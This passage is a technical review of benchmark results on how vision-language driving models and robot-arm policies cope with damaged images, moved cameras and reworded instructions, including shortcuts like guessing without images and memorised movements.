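At first the models looked very robust. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, graded the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's planning score was 75.75 on clean images and averaged 75.36 on damaged ones, and its perception score went from 35.37 to 35.25. People who answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions did much worse on the damaged images. Their score fell from 47.67 to 38.32 on perception and from 69.51 to 54.09 on behaviour. (The people gave no explanations, which limited them to 50 points on a perception question, so 47.67 was close to their maximum.)

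Xie and colleagues then replaced the images with black ones, a text-only control that VLM-RobustBench also used. GPT-4o's planning score fell only to 73.21, and its perception score rose slightly. Its accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions, which doesn't depend on the grader, hardly changed either.

| Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy with black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
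| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o got 118 questions right with the image and 119 without it. But three of the seven models lost more than 20 points, so not all VLMs do as well without the image. Two of those three fell well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, probably because they often declined to choose. DriveBench counts declining as an error even though it is the best response to a black image, so a large drop in score can be a good sign.

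The behaviour questions are a weaker test of whether models use the image. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the image and 24.0% with a black image in its place. Its score was already near chance with the image, so removing the image had little room to lower it. People scored 69.5% on these questions.

### Why guessing worked

One cause is that some answers are much more common than others. In DriveLM's questions about the car's own behaviour, 78.6% of the correct answers were "going straight", and a model trained on such data learns to give that answer. Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, another driving dataset, where most answers are "stop" or "going ahead".

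DriveBench resampled its questions to even out the answers, but some imbalance remained. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to every perception question and scored 50%, so that was the correct answer to half of them. GPT-4o's 59% should therefore be compared with 50%, not with the 33% expected from random choice. Given the image, the best model in the table scored ten points higher than this constant answer, while people scored 93.3%, or 43 points higher.

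Even without an image, a model can do better than a constant answer because the wording of the questions contains clues. DriveBench identifies each object by the camera that shows it and its coordinates in the image, which run from 0 to 1 starting at the top left corner. One question asks what the object at (0.5443, 0.5639) in the rear camera is doing, with the options "turn left", "going ahead" and "turn right". That point is almost in the middle of the image, where a rear camera usually shows the road the car has just driven along. An object there is probably a vehicle following behind, so "going ahead" is the obvious guess.

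Qwen2-VL-72B gave this correct answer when given a black image. It explained that the object was in the centre of the image and that there were "no visible indicators of turning or stopping".

A model can also use an object's position to decide when to depart from its usual answer. As an invented example, suppose that "going ahead" is the correct answer to 50 of 100 questions, so a model that always gives it scores 50. Suppose also that 20 of the questions are about objects at the edge of a side camera's view, where 12 are turning left and only four are going ahead. A model that answers "turn left" for those 20 gains 12 points and loses four, so it scores 58 without seeing any images. Xie and colleagues mapped Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to black images by camera and position, and concluded that such cues could explain its guesses.

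The third cause is the grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, which received the correct answer and a text description of the object but never the image. For a multiple-choice perception question, it gave 50 points for the right option and up to 50 for the explanation. In the rear-camera example, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 75 points with the real image and 75 with the black one. With the real image, its explanation wrongly placed a car seen by the rear camera "in the lane ahead". The grader also gave both answers ten of the 15 points for awareness of weather and sensor conditions, although neither mentioned these conditions.

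The scoring of open questions favors plausible prose even more. On the open perception questions, 30 of the 100 points were for concise, clear and grammatical writing. In a planning example, GPT-4o had to name actions that could cause a collision. It received 87 points for listing sudden acceleration and changing lanes, which would be a reasonable answer on almost any road.

The grade also depended on how much information the grader was given. One answer scored 86 when the grader was given only the correct answer, 65 when it was also given the question, and 60 when a description of the object was added. Older metrics that count shared words can reward a model for matching the phrasing of the reference answers. DriveLM-Agent came first on one of them, ROUGE-L, because it had learned that phrasing in training, but it fell behind GPT-4o when GPT-3.5-turbo did the grading. *Robust Driving QA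 through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports the same problem, with some metrics behaving as if they scored correctness without using the image.

### Noticing that the image is damaged

A driving model should at least report when it has no clear view of the road. Xie and colleagues used two tests to check whether models could do this.

The researchers first mentioned the damage in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". Accuracy on the perception questions fell for most models. GPT-4o lost 13 points on dark images and 14 on heavily compressed video, and LLaVA-NeXT lost about 20 on average. Many of the new responses stated that it was impossible to tell how the object was moving. Without the hint, the same models usually gave a confident answer.

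This shows that the models could decline, but it is weaker evidence that they had detected the damage. A question that mentions a crashed camera suggests that something is wrong, and a model might decline for that reason alone. A better experiment would also mention damage when the images are clean. If the model declined just as often, it would be reacting to the wording.

In the other test, models had to name the kind of damage in an image. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time for weather and lighting, but only 29% for water or obstacles on the lens. LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model that always answered "going ahead", identified blur in 80% of cases, so it could evidently extract information from the image that didn't affect its driving answers.

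Xie and colleagues used this ability in the ICCV version. A VLM named the type of damage, and software then applied a filter trained to remove it before a separate detector detected objects. This recovered about a quarter of the detection quality that two detectors had lost. The method only works if something prompts the VLM to assess the image. Failure to detect a blinded camera is also an issue in the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance.

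### Limits of DriveBench

Most of the tests used single frames, which often can't show whether a car is moving. Xie and colleagues report that the pattern also held when models received several frames.

The selection of questions is a more serious problem. To avoid questions that no single image could answer, Xie and colleagues favoured those that GPT-4o answered correctly, taking a correct answer as a sign that the image contained enough evidence. But GPT-4o could also have been right because the answer was easy to guess from the object's position. In that case, the selection would have favoured guessable questions, which could make the black-image result look stronger than it would be on an unfiltered set.

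The human scores come from only 15 of the 200 moments, so the exact size of the human decline is uncertain. DriveBench shows that a model can score well on a driving benchmark without using the image. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and developers have since replaced them, so the results don't show how today's models behave.

### Planned paths under corruption

A planner outputs a path, so polished prose cannot raise its score. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested planners on 250 nuScenes scenes with 5,689 frames. The researchers altered the camera images to imitate darkness, excessive brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, and altered the lidar data for every condition except darkness. Each planner proposed a path for the next three seconds. The researchers measured the path's average distance from the one the human driver had taken, and how often the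 proposed paths would have led to a collision.

| Planner | Path error, clean / worst condition | Collision rate, clean / worst condition |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no language model) | 0.66 m / 1.18 m | 0.13% / 1.18% |
| VAD (no language model) | 0.72 m / 1.11 m | 0.22% / 0.89% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m / 0.86 m | 0.29% / 0.50% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m / 1.10 m | 0.58% / 0.58% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m / 0.65 m | 0.18% / 0.31% |
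| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 m / 0.57 m | 0.14% / 0.25% |

Motion blur multiplied UniAD's collision rate by nine, while the rates for planners built on VLMs changed much less. Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based planners are more robust to sensor damage. Their own planner, RoboDriveVLM, is the strongest evidence for this because it was also accurate on clean images.

OpenEMMA's robustness is less convincing. Its collision rate never rose noticeably under corruption, but on clean images it was already higher than UniAD's in fog. OpenEMMA also receives the car's speed and the curvature of its path over the previous five seconds, and DriveVLM receives the path over the previous two seconds. Since cars mostly continue as they were, a planner can get a fairly accurate path by extending the recent motion, without using the cameras. Testing the planners on black images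 would show how much of their robustness comes from this, but the six conditions don't include such a test. Liao and colleagues also rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from their published descriptions, so the original systems might perform differently.

They found a further problem that a planner without a language model doesn't have. A VLM writes its path as text, and sometimes the text contains no usable path. Standard metrics leave such cases out, so Liao and colleagues added a penalty:

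MCC = (collision rate under corruption / collision rate on clean data) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

An MCC of 100% means no change. The tests also covered damaged text instructions, including a malicious command, and here the penalty for invalid outputs was too small. RoboDriveVLM gave no usable path in 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. On the remaining frames its collision rate was 0.10%, lower than the 0.14% on clean data. The penalty and the lower collision rate roughly cancelled out, giving an MCC of 101%. By this measure, a planner that fails to produce a path about half the time is about as safe as before. Reporting invalid outputs separately, or counting each one as a failure, is more informative.

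All of these are open-loop results, so they don't show whether a planner could recover after drifting off course.

### The RoboSense Challenge

DriveBench also became the basis of a competition in 2025. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's driving track, in which teams built systems to answer perception, prediction and planning questions from damaged images. The organisers' baseline, the unmodified VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a final score of 43.5%, and the winning team, TQL, reached 61.0%.

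TQL started with InternVL3-8B, a VLM with 8 billion parameters. It first trained the model on practice answers with step-by-step reasoning, written by a larger model, and then on the official data and artificially damaged images. It also gave more weight to rare question types and combined several models' answers by voting. The runner-up, UCAS-CSU, concentrated on prompting a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It wrote a separate prompt for each question type and included explicit rules about the camera layout and how to interpret the rear view.

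The individual scores are harder to interpret than the ranking. In the second phase, which counted for 80% of the result, TQL identified the type of damage in every question that asked about it, but scored 53.1% on multiple-choice perception questions, below the unmodified baseline's 78.6% and its own 92.5% in the first phase. A system that recognises fog perfectly may still misjudge what a car in the fog is doing. Another team's system scored 99.0% on the same multiple-choice questions but only 35.2% on open questions about objects, which suggests that it had learned the pattern of the multiple-choice answers more than how to read the scene.

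Most of the winner's lead came from open-ended questions, which a language model graded. The leaderboard has no scores for black images, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement from 43.5% to 61.0% came from better use of the cameras and how much from better guesses or wording.

### Calibration: does the model know when it is wrong?

A car can accept an answer from a VLM, or it can slow down, wait for the next frame or rely on lidar instead. Choosing between these options requires an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

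Suppose a car enters a junction only if the model is at least 99% confident that the way is clear. A well-calibrated model is wrong at most once in 100 such decisions. If the model's "99%" answers are right only 90% of the time, it is wrong ten times in 100, and the threshold is less safe than it appears. Bad weather makes this worse if it lowers the model's accuracy but not its confidence.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They tested five recent models with at most 10 billion parameters, a limit they chose because a car has little time and computing power for each answer. Two of the models, DriveFusionQA-4B and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, are specialized for driving. The researchers altered the images in four sets of driving questions to simulate glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens.

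They used two measures of calibration. For the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 40 are right, its ECE is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49.

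Two of the five models were badly calibrated on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of questions about counting, finding and comparing objects. Qwen3.5-9B answered 42.1% correctly on clean images, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 49.5 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was the sum of the two, about 92%. Under glare, its accuracy fell by almost a third, to 29.5%, and its ECE rose to 63.4 points, so on the same assumption its average confidence was still about 93%. Gemma4-E4B's figures under glare are nearly identical.

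A model can be perfectly calibrated and still report confidence that is useless for sorting good answers from bad ones, for example if it is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. Mammen and colleagues therefore also computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better reliability score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 50%. Their reliability score also depends on how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer. On DrivingVQA, a set of questions from French driving theory tests, DriveFusionQA-4B had the lowest ECE of the five models on clean images but an AUROC of only 49%. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's AUROC from 65% to 52%, so the score stopped being useful as errors became more common.

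How robust the models looked also depended heavily on the questions. On DrivingVQA, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than about two points. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by nearly 13 points, Gemma4-E4B's by eight and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's by seven. Knowledge of traffic rules helps a model answer a theory question even if the picture is poor, but it doesn't help with counting pedestrians at a crossing. Under several corruptions on NuScenes-QA-mini, the AUROC of these three models was lower than on clean images, so the signal had become less reliable, but it stayed above 50%. Mammen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models still use some of what the image shows, though they did not include a text-only control, which would have tested that directly.

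They also tried a method that emphasises the parts of the image the model attends to most. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on clean DrivingVQA images by 7.4 points but worsened its calibration. With one of the models, the method added up to three seconds of computation, which is far too long for a moving car.

Mammen and colleagues describe three other recent tests that use a wider range of conditions. The Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB) applies 20 perturbations to irregular driving situations and scores both the decision and the reasoning behind it. AWDB uses video from winter driving, and ObsDriveBench combines camera, lidar and radar data from real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Real weather avoids the artificial look of image filters, but researchers cannot replay the identical scene in sunshine, so the effect of the weather is harder to isolate. Mammen and colleagues note that tests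 of this kind have mostly measured lost accuracy rather than calibration.

### Do newer models still answer without looking?

At least one current model does use the image. *HumanVQA* (2026), which is not about driving, reports that GPT-6-Luna answered 88.4% of its questions correctly with the image and 54.3% without it.

Models can get some questions right without an image just by guessing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examines a common rule that labels a question answerable from text alone if at least one of several models gets it right without the picture. If five models guess at random on a yes/no question, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. For the five models the paper tested, the figure was 86%, lower than random guessing would give. A text-only score is meaningful only when compared with the score from guessing, including always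 giving the same answer, which scored 50% on DriveBench.

Test designers can also make answers harder to guess. For *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) wrote 5,053 multiple-choice questions about traffic in six countries. They tried to keep the wording from revealing the answer and included wrong options that would be right in another country. They attribute most of the open models' errors to missing knowledge of local traffic rules rather than to misreading the image.

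On the road, a clear picture that lacks the evidence needed to answer a question is more common than an obvious failure like a black image. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a benchmark built around such cases. The model gets each question twice, once with all the necessary nuScenes frames and once without an essential part of the evidence. For example, a car may still be visible, but the earlier frames that would show whether it is moving are missing. The model should answer the first time and decline the second.

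All five models often answered when they should have declined. Gemma-4-12B did so in 30% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 51% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B in 71%. Gemma-4-12B, the best of the five, got both halves of the pair right for only 44% of questions.

The most striking result came from questions about motion, like the one in DriveBench's rear-camera example. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% of them correctly with full evidence. Although it had the option to decline, it both answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it on only 1.1%. An ordinary benchmark would report only the 83.2%, which doesn't show that the model would have answered without the full evidence too. This failure differs somewhat from answering from a black image, because a still picture of a car in the middle of a lane is some evidence that the car is moving.

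Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of questions with and without the evidence, then tested them on separate scenes. Unsupported answers fell sharply, to 0.4% and 1.7%, and accuracy with full evidence rose to more than 80% for both models, so cautious models don't have to be less useful. However, the training and test scenes both came from nuScenes, and the researchers removed evidence in the same ways in both. The models may have learned rules that work for this format, such as declining any motion question that comes with a single frame. Testing them on another dataset, with evidence missing for reasons such as a dirty lens or a parked lorry, would show whether they had learned something more general.

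## LIBERO-Plus: robot arms when the camera, lighting or starting position changes

Tests of robot policies avoid the grading problems of DriveBench because a robot arm either puts the bowl on the plate or fails, and a plausible sentence earns no credit. Policies can still pass these tests by using shortcuts, and researchers found a large one in LIBERO, the most widely used test of this kind.

### Why LIBERO scores stopped separating models

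Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *LIBERO*, a collection of 130 household tasks for a simulated robot arm, to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each task has a written instruction, a starting arrangement of objects and a goal. The simulator checks the goal as a set of logical conditions, such as the bowl being on the plate. People steered the simulated arm to record 50 demonstrations of each task.

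VLA developers adopted LIBERO as a simpler test, in which they train a model on the demonstrations for 40 of the tasks and then have it attempt each one 50 times, for 2,000 attempts in all. The 40 tasks form four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot must choose between two identical bowls by their position. The Object suite has a different target item in each task. The Goal suite keeps the same objects in the same places and changes only what the robot should do with them. The tasks in the Long suite have several steps.

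With 2,000 attempts and a success rate of 97%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. Two models therefore have to differ by about one point before the gap is unlikely to be chance. Three models score too close together for LIBERO to rank them. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA, scores 97.1%. A version trained on all four suites together scores 97.6%, and RIPT-VLA, which adds trial-and-error practice, scores 97.5%.

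LIBERO also tests models on almost exactly the tasks they trained on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as the training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see. So although LIBERO is a closed-loop test, a model can do very well by memorising one movement for each task.

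Policies with similar LIBERO scores can differ greatly in robustness. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares two policies that use the same video-generation model and perform about equally well on LIBERO. When the researchers altered the camera, lighting and other conditions, one policy's success rate was 26.8 percentage points higher than the other's.

### Seven kinds of change

The altered tasks in that comparison come from *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark that Fei, Wang and colleagues released in October 2025. They generated 14,000 variants of the 40 LIBERO tasks, each with one of seven kinds of perturbation. They removed variants that all or most of their baseline models could solve and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. A model normally trains on the original demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

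The table shows success rates in percent for OpenVLA-OFT, for a version of it without the wrist camera, and for π0 (pi-zero), Physical Intelligence's VLA, which produces movements by refining random noise.

| Perturbation | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera | distance, position or angle of the camera that views the scene | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
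| Arm position | joint angles at the start | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Language | wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | textures of the room and table | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | blur and artificial fog | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Layout | extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

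These figures come from the tests before filtering. On the final 10,030 variants, which exclude many easy ones, OpenVLA-OFT scores slightly lower, at 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% from a new arm position. Its overall success rate is 69.6%, compared with 53.6% for π0.

Some of the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus are large, although Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest. The camera can move back to twice its original distance or swing far around the scene, as if someone had mounted it somewhere else. The variants that turn the camera on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees are closer to an accidental knock. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports these cases separately for π0.5, the successor to π0, trained with one fixed camera and no wrist view. Its success rate was 91.1% with the camera in its usual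 place, 45.7% after a small turn, 13.2% after a move around the scene and 1.1% after a change of distance.

The lowest figures in the π0 column are weak evidence against the model's design, because they describe only one trained copy. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists a rerun of π0 that succeeded 61.0% of the time with a moved camera and 40.8% from a new arm position, compared with 13.8% and 6.0% for the original entry on the filtered benchmark. Differences in training or test set-up probably caused the gap.

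LIBERO scores did partly predict performance on LIBERO-Plus, with a correlation of about 0.84 between the two overall scores across the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested. Several of those models are closely related, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be from ten independent models, but LIBERO did separate weak models from strong ones. It was much less useful for comparing the highest-scoring models. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 95.3% on LIBERO and UniVLA scored 95.2%, but on LIBERO-Plus they scored 55.8% and 42.9%.

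### Black images and moved objects

Fei and colleagues first replaced all camera images with black frames to find out what the models relied on. Success fell to nearly zero, so the robot policies clearly use their cameras. Some driving models in DriveBench, by contrast, had answered just as well without a picture.

With only the camera that views the whole scene blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. The wrist camera gives a close view of the gripper and the object, and changes in room lighting affect that view less. This camera also explains much of the difference between the two OpenVLA-OFT columns. But LIBERO-Plus never shifts the wrist camera relative to the hand, so its camera scores don't show what happens when someone knocks the wrist camera out of position. A new starting position for the arm does change the wrist camera's initial view, which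 may be why the OpenVLA-OFT version without a wrist camera did slightly better on that test.

A policy can depend on images without using them to locate the target. Fei and colleagues split the layout variants into those that add unrelated objects and those that move the target. For five models, including π0, adding objects made little difference, but moving the target sharply reduced success. This suggests that the models had learned where the target usually is.

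Zhou and colleagues found more direct signs of memorised movements. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. They also moved objects by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 kept succeeding at some tasks until about 0.4.

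The two benchmarks give very different results for this weakness. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 still succeed in 70–77% of layout variants on LIBERO-Plus, while several models' success rates fall to zero on LIBERO-PRO. The LIBERO-Plus figure combines trials where the target moved with trials that only added harmless objects, and success also depends on how far the target moves. A single layout score is therefore of little use for predicting how a robot will handle parts that arrive in unpredictable positions.

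### Instructions that made no difference

Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 points on average across the ten models, the second-smallest loss among the seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. Some of the new wordings were difficult, such as one that replaced "plate" with "the flat surface used for holding food".

A model with a good command of language would cope with such rewording, but so would a model that ignored the instruction. To tell the two apart, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction in one test and named a different object in another. Deleting the instruction should make a model that relies on it perform worse, and naming a different object should change what the arm does, while neither change should affect the movements of a model that ignores the instruction.

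OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers swapped the target, for example by asking for butter instead of alphabet soup when both were in the scene, success fell almost to zero. Recordings show the arm still picking up the soup and putting it in the basket, which suggests that the problem was not simply that the model had never learned to pick up butter from that spot. Zhou and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx".

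The training data allowed this shortcut. If a particular arrangement of groceries always comes with the request for soup, the picture alone determines the right movement. A model that ignores the words then matches the demonstrations as closely as one that uses them, so training does not correct it. Liu and colleagues found an early hint of this in the original LIBERO experiments, where full task descriptions worked no better than encoded task numbers.

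The Goal suite removes this cue by using the same scene for all ten tasks. Rewording did matter there, as OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of reworded Object tasks but only 53.2% of reworded Goal tasks. Fei and colleagues nevertheless report that a blank instruction caused a significant loss only on the Long suite. This is hard to explain for the Goal suite, where only the instruction indicates which of the ten tasks to perform.

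The conclusion in *LIBERO-Plus* that models tend to ignore instructions completely is therefore too broad, and a later experiment also counts against it. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing text to the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.4% of its original success rate, compared with about two-thirds under the other kinds of altered wording. Text that the model ignored could not have disrupted it this badly, so the words evidently affect what it does. Five of the seven models in that study did much better.

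One remedy is to standardise the instruction before the policy receives it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that turns every request into a fixed pair of a skill and an object, such as "pick up" and "mug". Its policy, w²VLA, succeeded in 88.6% of original tasks and 88.6% of reworded ones. The second figure mainly reflects the planner, since the policy received the same commands in both cases. Unlike the other models, w²VLA received the exact outlines of objects from the simulator. Its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera was moved, because it had learned which arm movement goes with each location in the image.

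### Two changes at once

A robot in a warehouse may face a moved camera and poor light on the same day. Fei and colleagues tested whether the combined effect was worse than the separate effects would suggest. They used a measure called the compositionality gap, the covariance of two perturbations among successful trials. For perturbations A and B:

Δ = P(A and B | success) − P(A | success) × P(B | success)

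The calculation gives equal weight to four conditions: neither perturbation, A alone, B alone and both. Suppose that a robot makes 100 attempts under each, with these invented results:

| | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Normal camera | 90 successes | 70 successes |
| Moved camera | 60 successes | 30 successes |

Of the robot's 250 successes, 90 (36%) happen with a moved camera, 100 (40%) in dim light and 30 (12%) with both. If the two perturbations were independent among the successes, both would be present in 0.36 × 0.40, or 14.4%, of them. The gap is 0.12 − 0.144 = −0.024, which is negative, so the combination does extra harm.

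The size of the gap is hard to interpret, so it is more useful to compare the success rate under both perturbations with the rate at which the gap would be zero. That rate is the product of the two single-perturbation success rates divided by the success rate with neither. In the invented example, it is 60% × 70% / 90%, or about 47%, but the robot succeeded only 30% of the time.

Fei and colleagues ran the test on OpenVLA-OFT with six of the seven perturbations, leaving out language, and recorded success rates over 2,000 trials. The model succeeded 57.3% of the time with a moved camera, 85.8% with a new background and 37.7% with both. If the two effects were independent, and the model succeeded at its usual rate of 97.1% with neither change, the rate with both would have been about 51%. With a moved camera and a new arm position, the model succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with the 23%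 expected if those effects were independent.

By the same calculation, all 15 pairs fall below the expected rate. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) for 12 of them, and for five after a strict correction for running 15 tests. This experiment used only one model, so the size of the effect may differ for other models. For this one, measuring each change separately and multiplying the results would overestimate the success rate when two changes are combined.

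### Scores in 2026

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained ABot-M0, an existing VLA design, using a 4-billion-parameter VLM as a component. The model succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the original LIBERO tasks and, without further training, in 80.03% on the LIBERO-Plus variants. The LIBERO-Plus result is about ten points above OpenVLA-OFT's, although the model's LIBERO score is slightly lower. Success was 94.9% with changed lighting and 94.1% with new backgrounds, but only 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% when the arm started in a new position.

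A single attempt per variant gives little evidence of how consistently a robot performs. The RoboSeed logs happen to contain repeated results for 101 tasks, and the outcomes conflict for three of them. These conflicts have a negligible effect on the total, but a factory operator would want to know which tasks a robot completes only some of the time.

*ΔWAM* describes a world-action model, which learns to predict future video as well as actions. The model succeeded in 96.2% of variants with a new arm position, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The model in *Flex-π* (2026) did better with a moved camera (91.6%) than with a new arm position (70.1%). In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a new action head, MCF-Proto, to improve on OpenVLA-OFT's scores for both camera and arm changes.

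| Model | Original tasks (%) | Moved camera (%) | New arm position (%) | All variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 69.6 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 80.0 |
| MCF-Proto | 97.7 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.7 |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 82.8 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| *Flex-π* | 98.4 | 91.6 | 70.1 | 88.6 |

For MCF-Proto and ΔWAM, the last column is the average of the seven category scores, weighted by the number of variants in each category. *ΔWAM* reports a total of 87.8%, but the weighted average of its category scores is 82.8%, which places it below π0.5 instead of above it.

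The original scores in the table span less than two points, but the overall scores span 19, so LIBERO-Plus can separate these models for now. The camera and arm columns also show that robustness to one change poorly predicts robustness to the other. This makes sense because moving the camera changes only the picture, while changing the arm's starting position also changes the correct movement, so a memorised path leads to the wrong place.

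### Changes to the models that helped

Most action heads describe movements in coordinates fixed to the room, so pulling open a north-facing drawer requires different numbers from pulling open an east-facing one. MCF-Proto instead predicts a rotation R for the current situation, works out the movement x in the rotated coordinates, and converts it back to room coordinates as Rx. Similar actions can then have similar values of x. The policy also builds each movement from a small set of reusable patterns. Yang and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and reported a 66.0% success rate from new arm positions, against 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT.

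Another approach is to train the policy to predict what will happen next. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested four ways of doing this, and all four scored higher on LIBERO-Plus than a policy trained on actions alone. But prediction does not guarantee robustness. Fast-WAM, the weaker policy in the *Faster-WAM* comparison, also learns from future video, yet it succeeds in only 51.5% of the variants.

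*ΔWAM* offers one possible reason. Most of a future frame, such as the wall behind the table, looks the same whatever the robot does, so a model can predict it well without learning much about the effects of its actions. The researchers used a separate simulator model to estimate which parts of the future would change if the action were slightly different, and penalised prediction errors in those parts more heavily. In their own comparison, average success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 79.0% to 87.8%, though the problem with the stated total makes the exact gain uncertain.

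*StellaVLA* (2026) gives the policy a demonstration of the task as part of its input. It scored 85.1% overall, about ten points above the policy it was compared with. The gain was 23.5 points for camera changes but only 0.1 for layout changes, because the demonstration showed the objects in their old positions.

Some changes bring smaller gains. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVA*, raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall score from 69.6% to 72.6% by weakening the parts of the image that seemed irrelevant to the instruction. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because the standard deviation across five random seeds was only 0.43 points. Few of the other results include such a check.

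### Training on the perturbations

The most direct way to raise a LIBERO-Plus score is to train on similar changes. Fei and colleagues did this with more than 20,000 successful runs, produced by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes. They kept the training variants separate from the test variants, for example by using camera angles that differed by 5 degrees.

Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and the overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success from new arm positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training data contained no new arm positions, and replaying the same commands could not easily have supplied them, because the hand would end up somewhere else. The model improved most where the training data resembled the test, as one would expect if LIBERO-Plus became another fixed target.

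Huang and colleagues found that this kind of training can also make a model worse at the original tasks. They trained π0.5 on the public LIBERO-Plus camera data, again without the wrist view. Its success rate rose from 16.8% to 74.7% with a moved camera, but fell from 91.1% to 78.7% on the original tasks.

They then tried pairs of images. For each moment in a demonstration, they rendered the same scene from the usual camera and from a moved one, and trained the model to produce the recorded action for both. This alone gave 79.8% with a moved camera and 93.6% on the original tasks. Next, they added a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs for the two images. If v₀ and v₁ are those outputs and u is the correct value, the loss is:

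½[(v₀ − u)² + (v₁ − u)²] + λ(v₁ − v₀)²

If the correct value is 4 and the model outputs 3 for one view and 5 for the other, the average is right and all of the error comes from disagreement between the views. The last term increases the penalty for that disagreement without changing the correct answer. With this term, the success rate reached 87.2% with a moved camera and 94.2% on the original tasks.

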